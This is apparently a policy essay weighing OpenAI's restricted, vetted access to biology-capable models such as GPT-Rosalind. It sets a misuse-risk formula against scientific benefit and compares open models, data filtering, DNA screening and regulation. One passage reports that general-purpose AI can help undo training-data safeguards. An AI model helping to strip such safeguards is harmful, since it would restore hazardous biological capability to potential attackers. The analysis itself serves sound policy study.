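To show that p is below 1 in 200,000, OpenAI would need 600,000 laboratory-years without an incident, which would take 1,000 approved laboratories 600 years. Showing that p is below the easier break-even of 1 in 20,000 would still take them 60 years, and OpenAI would have to be sure that it had detected every attempt.

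### What laboratories gain

The scientific benefit of vetted access is easier to measure than the misuse risk, but hardly anyone has measured it. The benefit is only what a laboratory gains beyond the ordinary service. Academics in OpenAI's free ChatGPT programme reported time savings, but these don't show that gain because the academics were working under the ordinary limits.

In the eight-week Hong trial, the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than the internet group and needed fewer attempts. For assembling DNA, the chatbot group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, so it asked for the correct ones about as often as the internet group. An experienced technician wouldn't need help with growing cells, so a vetted laboratory would probably gain less than six days on that task. It might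 gain more on unfamiliar ones.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest larger gains in work done on a computer, particularly for a scientist who moves into a new field. The same results are evidence for a larger u, because help that lets an immunologist do a virologist's analysis also brings a malicious immunologist closer to an attack. Anyone who argues that vetted access is very useful to experts should therefore expect u to be higher for those experts.

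Laboratory work is also only part of producing a medicine. According to OpenAI figures in Axios's April report on GPT-Rosalind, it takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from choosing a drug target to US approval, and a drug that enters clinical trials has a one in ten chance of approval. At that time, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had passed phase 3 trials. Saving a few weeks in the lab would barely shorten a 12-year process, unless better early research also led companies to choose drugs more likely to work.

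Saved wages may still understate b. The formula counts the full cost of a rare disaster, so it should count rare successes too. If one laboratory-year in 10,000 led to a discovery worth $1 billion that would not have happened otherwise, the average benefit would be $100,000 per laboratory-year, twice the amount in the example. A vaccine developer might have a better chance of such a discovery than a company that analyses existing drugs.

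OpenAI wrote in its June 2026 biodefence plan that evaluation must cover "both sides of the ledger", meaning the added misuse risk and the improvement in defensive work, and promised to measure real-world results. It could do this with a lottery, which it has already used to allocate free academic access. If it held one for a group of eligible laboratories waiting for GPT-Rosalind, it could compare those admitted first with those still waiting, and count completed experiments instead of asking researchers to estimate how much time they saved.

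### Is restriction worth the cost?

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, thinks companies restrict their strongest models because they are "genuinely worried" about what those models can do, according to an April 2026 TIME article republished by Jaano Junction as *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*. The support of James Diggans, the Twist Bioscience executive, also carries some weight, since the restrictions directly burden people in his position.

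According to Vesti.bg's version of the article, Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that people are known to want and carry out cyberattacks, but that there is no comparable record for biological risks. Supporters of restriction can reply that one large attack would outweigh many years of lost research. Critics can reply that the lack of a record is evidence that the probability of an attack is small.

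Some scientists also think u is small at present. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told The New York Times that today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity risk, according to a Greek account, Enikos.gr's *New York Times*. He expects this could change with models designed specifically for biology. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes the virologist Gustavo Palacios of Mount Sinai, who compared viruses to complex machines. It also reports that some scientists stressed that making a viable virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated practical work.

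These doubts are a good reason to loosen limits for people who lack a laboratory, because u is smallest for them, but a weaker reason to do so for vetted virologists, who have the equipment and practice. OpenAI's programmes instead loosen limits for the virologists, on the grounds that their research gains the most. Under the formula, that is right only if their higher b outweighs their possibly higher u.

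### When other models answer

Critics also argue that OpenAI's restrictions achieve little when a blocked user can turn to another company or to an open-weight model. Vesti.bg cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models have typically trailed proprietary ones by three to seven months. If that lag continued, a model as capable as the first GPT-Rosalind would be freely available by about the end of 2026.

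An alternative reduces both u and b, because someone whom OpenAI refuses could get most of the help elsewhere. If a free model offered 90% of the same help, both would fall to a tenth of their former values, and the break-even p would stay the same. The existence of alternatives therefore doesn't by itself favour looser limits, but it makes OpenAI's choice matter less and expensive vetting harder to justify. If b were $5,000, a $10,000 review would cost more than the access was worth, even with no risk of misuse.

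The critics have a better case when honest scientists find it harder than attackers do to switch to another model. For example, a hospital laboratory might not be allowed to send patients' data to another company, and its staff might lack the skill to run a large model themselves. OpenAI's limits would then seriously hinder the laboratory but barely hinder an attacker.

Even a delay of a few months can be useful to OpenAI, because its June plan was to build defensive tools with trusted partners before less responsible people could use similar capabilities for harm. That works only if the partners produce the tools in time, and the plan gave them no deadlines.

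### Does gating serve sales?

A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI gains commercially from the restrictions. GPT-Rosalind-6 costs more than GPT-6 Astra, so customers pay extra to loosen limits that OpenAI set. TIME found it unclear why the company had restricted the original GPT-Rosalind in particular.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. OpenAI gives Rosalind Biodefense developers free access, and a strict default annoys far more paying customers than could buy GPT-Rosalind. The Decoder's summary of the Journal's investigation also describes commercial or scientific pressure to loosen the limits. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, and OpenAI reportedly lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025. It has since treated newer models, including Astra, as High.

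Whether money affects access decisions matters more than OpenAI's motive. OpenAI could show whether it does by publishing approval rates for paying and sponsored applicants with similar security controls. If paying applicants were approved much more often, the suspicion that money affects decisions would be justified.

### Other ways to limit dangerous help

Managed access is any scheme in which a developer decides who may use a capability and on what conditions, as OpenAI does in its programmes. Differential access, a narrower idea, gives defenders a capability earlier or in a stronger form than everyone else. Rosalind Biodefense fits that description better than Trusted Access for Biology Research, which also covers ordinary commercial research.

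SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark reserves some dual-use answers for verified scientists, so it also amounts to a proposal for tiered access. Because it sorts individual questions, it gives a developer more guidance than approving a laboratory's general purpose would.

Anthropic's near-total block on biology queries at Fable 5's launch widened the gap between its tiers, which lowers the risk from unvetted users but forces more scientists with harmless questions to seek special permission. Anthropic also puts more emphasis on keeping records. A company that trusts its vetting and monitoring can justify a strict default, but that default does more damage if the vetting leaves out many good scientists.

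According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Google DeepMind intends to work with the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab and will also look to provide trusted access to its leading Gemini models and specialised science models.

Developers can also limit what a model learns. Axios reported that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI. Such controls matter most for open-weight models trained directly on genetic sequences, since developers can't monitor people who have downloaded the models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says some developers remove dangerous pathogens' sequences from the training data, which makes the model worse at hazardous tasks but keeps it useful for others. GovAI warns that general-purpose AI can help people undo such safeguards.

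Filtering the data also takes the ability away from vaccine researchers who study those pathogens. A developer could train a second model on the full data and offer it only to vetted laboratories, but it would need to protect that model from theft.

| Measure | What it changes | Cost to scientists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted tiers | Lowers p if the vetting works | Paperwork, and ordinary limits for those without a sponsor | Malicious insiders and stolen accounts |
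| Early access for defenders | Lowers H if it produces better countermeasures | Other researchers wait | Open models may catch up first |
| Removing hazardous training data | Lowers u for everyone | Pathogen researchers lose help as well | Skilled users may restore the ability |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Lowers u whichever model an attacker uses | Delays to some orders | No effect on people who already have the material |

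DNA screening is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on any AI company. The US government recently introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which received "tempered praise from biosecurity experts" in a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better screening lowers u, so OpenAI could answer biologists more freely.

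### Who should decide

OpenAI currently decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Conor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected in TIME, comparing this to letting companies decide how much pollution to put in drinking water. He thinks that decision belongs to government, even if government makes it badly. Mark DeSaulnier, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks the federal government has a role, and Wildeford doesn't see how government involvement could be avoided.

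The formula supports part of this objection. The laboratory and OpenAI receive most of the benefit, b, while an epidemic would harm people who never agreed to the risk. No company could pay $1 trillion in damages, so even one that takes liability seriously has too little financial reason to avoid the worst outcomes. A company can also be too cautious, since it would be blamed for an attack but not for a vaccine that arrived a year late.

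US law leaves most of these decisions to the companies, which generally don't have to report users who ask about biological weapons, according to IBTimes UK. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed banning the use of AI to produce biological weapons and prohibiting companies from allowing it, according to Enikos.gr. That would write into law a restriction OpenAI already imposes, but it wouldn't determine who should get detailed help with growing a virus for a vaccine.

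A regulator would lack the same numbers that OpenAI lacks, and could be slower to correct a mistake. But it could require every developer to report attempted misuse in the same form, which would improve the estimates of p. It could also pay for trials with trained biologists, which companies have little reason to publish if the results are alarming, and it could hear appeals from laboratories that a company had refused.

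The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab could do some of this work. It aims to use AI to speed up medical research and to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The Hindustan Times reports £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so as much as two-thirds of the money could come from companies whose safeguards the lab may have to judge.
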